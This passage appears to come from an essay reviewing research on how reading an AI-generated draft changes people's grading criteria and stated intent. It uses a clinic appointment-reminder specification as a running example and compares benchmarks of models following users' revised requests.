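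Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading. The researchers call this *criteria drift* and saw two forms of it, each in five of the nine participants. Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. For example, two people began by requiring every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and later wanted to require this of only most entities. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

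The change from "every" to "most" is hard to interpret. The participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could manage. Earlier grades also influenced later ones. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades.

The study was small. Most participants kept the task the researchers gave them, so they probably started with weaker preferences than a manager who has to run a clinic. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' grading criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs they happened to see. That is plausible, but no participant graded long enough to test it.

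### New wants, reactions and noise

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) later examined how much the output shapes the criteria. Experts and lay users in nutrition and maths teaching wrote criteria for three tasks in their field, as did five language models. All of them wrote criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an output.

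The criteria drifted here too. They also converged, because in the second round all three groups wrote about features of the output. Experts had often thought of their most valuable criteria, such as avoiding misconceptions, when they read the prompt. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written after seeing the output, especially by models, may fit a flawed response too closely. Similarly, a manager who reads fourteen clauses about timing, retries and logs will form opinions about those topics. Reading isn't purely passive, though, since experts also wrote criteria in response to errors, and lay users in response to gaps.

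Some changes may just be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual ratings moved much more. By the paper's calculation, one person's rating has to change by more than 4.4 points to be confident that their opinion changed. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same. Despite the title, this looks more like inconsistency than drift in any direction.

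A decision made for a reason is probably less likely to change than a score out of ten. If the manager changes a clause but can't say why, asking again a few days later would be an easy way to check whether they still want the change.

### Three reasons to change a clause

A draft can affect the manager's wants in three quite different ways.

Reading a draft can reveal a want that was already there. If the draft had included a clause saying that the text names the department, the manager would have objected at once, revealing R10. The manager's intent would not have changed, so a specification that names the department was wrong from the start.

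The manager can also learn something from the draft. Clause 10 covers failed deliveries, and the manager may never have considered that texts can fail. After reading it, the manager wants staff to phone patients whose texts don't arrive. This is a real change of intent, so it would be unfair to blame the model for leaving the phone calls out of its first draft.

The manager can also accept a suggestion just because it is already in the draft. Clause 2 specifies 24 hours, which sounds normal, so the manager leaves it alone. The clinic still refills its slots the same way, and the manager has learned no reason to prefer 24 hours.

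An experiment could separate these cases by giving some managers a draft that says 24 hours and others one that says 72. Managers who already knew what they wanted would correct either draft to two working days. If a fact in the draft changed their minds, it should do so whichever number they saw. But if each group ended up near the number it was shown, the preference would have come from the draft. Psychologists call this pull towards a number seen first *anchoring*. With a single manager, the closest equivalent is to ask, before showing any number, when the reminder should go out.

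### How readily people accept an AI's version

The strongest related experiment is about opinions rather than specifications. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,501 UK adults. Each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating from 0 to 100, then as bullet points and then as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote its own paragraph from one of these. Participants were told to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

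Participants edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. The AI versions made writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5). The less the model had to work from, the more it changed how the writer came across:

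| What the model received | Average change across 20 scales (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Only the rating | 10.5 points |
| Bullet points | 10.2 points |
| The full paragraph, to improve | 6.0 points |
| The full paragraph, to rewrite | 4.8 points |

The clinic manager's one sentence is closer to the top of this table. The manager is also in a weaker position than these writers, who had just written down their own view and could compare the two versions.

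Many writers accepted text that made them seem more extreme, even though writers said they would dislike this effect. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not reliably change how often people edited the text or preferred it.

These results show that people accept altered text, but Röttger and colleagues didn't measure whether the writers' opinions changed. The stakes were also low, and a manager who has to live with the result may read more carefully. Some writers may also have been right that the AI put their view better than they had.

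*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a likely explanation for such acceptance. People who write with AI suggestions switch from searching their memory for ideas to judging the ideas on the screen, and they still feel in control. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which biased models changed both what people wrote and their attitudes afterwards. If the same happens with specifications, a manager who accepts 24 hours out of inertia may soon sincerely want it.

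### Which intent should count

Fidelity could mean agreement with what the person intended when they gave the instruction, with their judgment after reading the draft, or with their satisfaction once they have the result. The clinic draft covers 70% of the manager's original requirements. But if the manager objects only to clause 14 after reading it and never thinks of R10, coverage is 100% under the second definition, because the draft contains everything the manager now wants.

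The best argument for judging a draft by the original intent is that the model can't influence that intent. If a draft could change the standard used to judge it, a persuasive model would look more faithful than an accurate one. The main objection is that the original intent is incomplete, since it doesn't cover questions the manager hadn't considered. Judging by it can also hold people to a choice they would now reject for good reasons.

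People are better informed after reading a draft, and asking for their judgment then respects their right to change their mind. It can also bring out wants that no hidden list would contain, as the rewritten requirements in Mircea and colleagues' study often seemed to do. But the draft may shape their approval more than their own views do. Röttger and colleagues tried choosing, from several AI paragraphs, the one least likely to distort the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but it also lowered approval, with writers preferring the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

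Satisfaction with the result reflects facts that nobody can learn from reading the draft. After a few months, the manager would know whether the clinic was refilling its slots and whether texts were reaching the wrong people. But that is too late to prevent harm, and satisfaction depends on the quality of the code as well as the specification. The manager might also be satisfied even though a patient, harmed when their appointment was revealed, never complained.

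People's standards can also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and included only pairs of models that hadn't changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Prompts may have become harder in ways the data didn't capture, but the rise remained after the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty.

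Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. Asking whether one reminder system is better than another may therefore give a more lasting answer than asking for a score.

The right standard seems to vary by clause. If the person already wanted something and has since learned nothing relevant, their original intent should count, even if they approved a draft that contradicts it. If they have learned something relevant, or never had a view, their later judgment is the better guide, preferably after they have seen more than one option. The person's satisfaction is most useful for finding false assumptions about the world, such as whose phone number is on file. Applying this rule requires a record of what the person wanted before reading the draft, which most people who type one sentence don't leave.

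### When users revise a request

When a person changes their mind, the model has to follow the new intent. Several 2026 benchmarks test whether models do this, and all of them treat the latest intent as the right one. They don't measure what caused the change, so a model that talked a user into something wouldn't lose points for it.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built their conversations backwards. They took tasks with known answers, made each one the user's final request, and had a model invent the earlier ones. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change that to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table. The final answer could then go through the task's original test. The full version had two new details, two revised values and two switches of task. These are the scores for GPT 5.5, one of nine models tested:

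| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (complete request in one message) | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Two new details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Two revised values | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Two switches of task | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All six changes | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revising a value did little damage, which is encouraging for a manager who only wants to correct clause 2. In maths and database queries, switching tasks did the most damage. The coding figures come from 50 tasks, so a difference of four percentage points is two tasks.

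*When Users Change Their Minds* put more outdated information into each conversation and found much larger losses. Its simulated users added, deleted and replaced requirements, and an answer that followed a withdrawn requirement would fail. Eight models fully solved between 58% and 64% of 125 tasks when given the final request directly, but between 18% and 26% in the hardest conversations. Most of the drop came from the revisions rather than the length of the conversation. In a comparison on the same tasks, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation in which the user kept confirming the same request, and 0.47 for a conversation of the same length with revisions.

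In tasks that involved calling software tools, a common error was putting the new value in the wrong place. If the clinic manager said "make it two working days", for example, the model might change the reply deadline in clause 14 instead of the sending time in clause 2. The paper also reports that agents often left out a goal the user had deleted. The user asked for this, so it isn't evidence that models drop goals that still apply.

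Models notice that a user has changed a request more reliably than they carry out the change. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* tested twelve models with a simulated user who withdrew or replaced part of a database request after seeing the model's first query. Each model dropped something from the query at least 94.9% of the time, but only about 45% to 55% of the new queries were correct. The first figure is generous because it includes queries that dropped the wrong condition. The second partly reflects how hard the queries were, and the main results have no comparison without a revision to show how much.

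Removing a condition was the hardest kind of change for ten of the twelve models, even though it leaves the simplest query. The models seem to have trouble working out which condition the user means. A model can also make the requested change but keep an earlier mistake. In one example, the user wanted coaches whose teams had losing seasons between 2000 and 2010, and then asked for all years. Two models removed the dates but kept using each coach's own record instead of the team's.

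Unlike the users in these tests, real people often change their minds without saying so. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, simulated users had limited patience for questions and could change their minds silently, sometimes because the agent's question had made them reconsider. On shopping tasks, agents that never asked anything succeeded after such a change 45.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the best method. Only a minority of failures still matched the outdated intent, so ignoring the change was not the usual problem. The simulator drew each new preference from a prepared set, so these results can't show how often a question changes a real person's mind.

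Restating the current request only partly helps. When Tack and colleagues repeated the user's full current intent at every turn, GPT 5.5's score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached with a single complete message. *When Users Change Their Minds* reports a similar remaining gap and suggests that conclusions drawn from an old requirement can persist after the requirement is dropped. The clinic's plan contains such a conclusion, "No calendar of working days is needed", which also has to be removed if the manager changes clause 2 to two working days.
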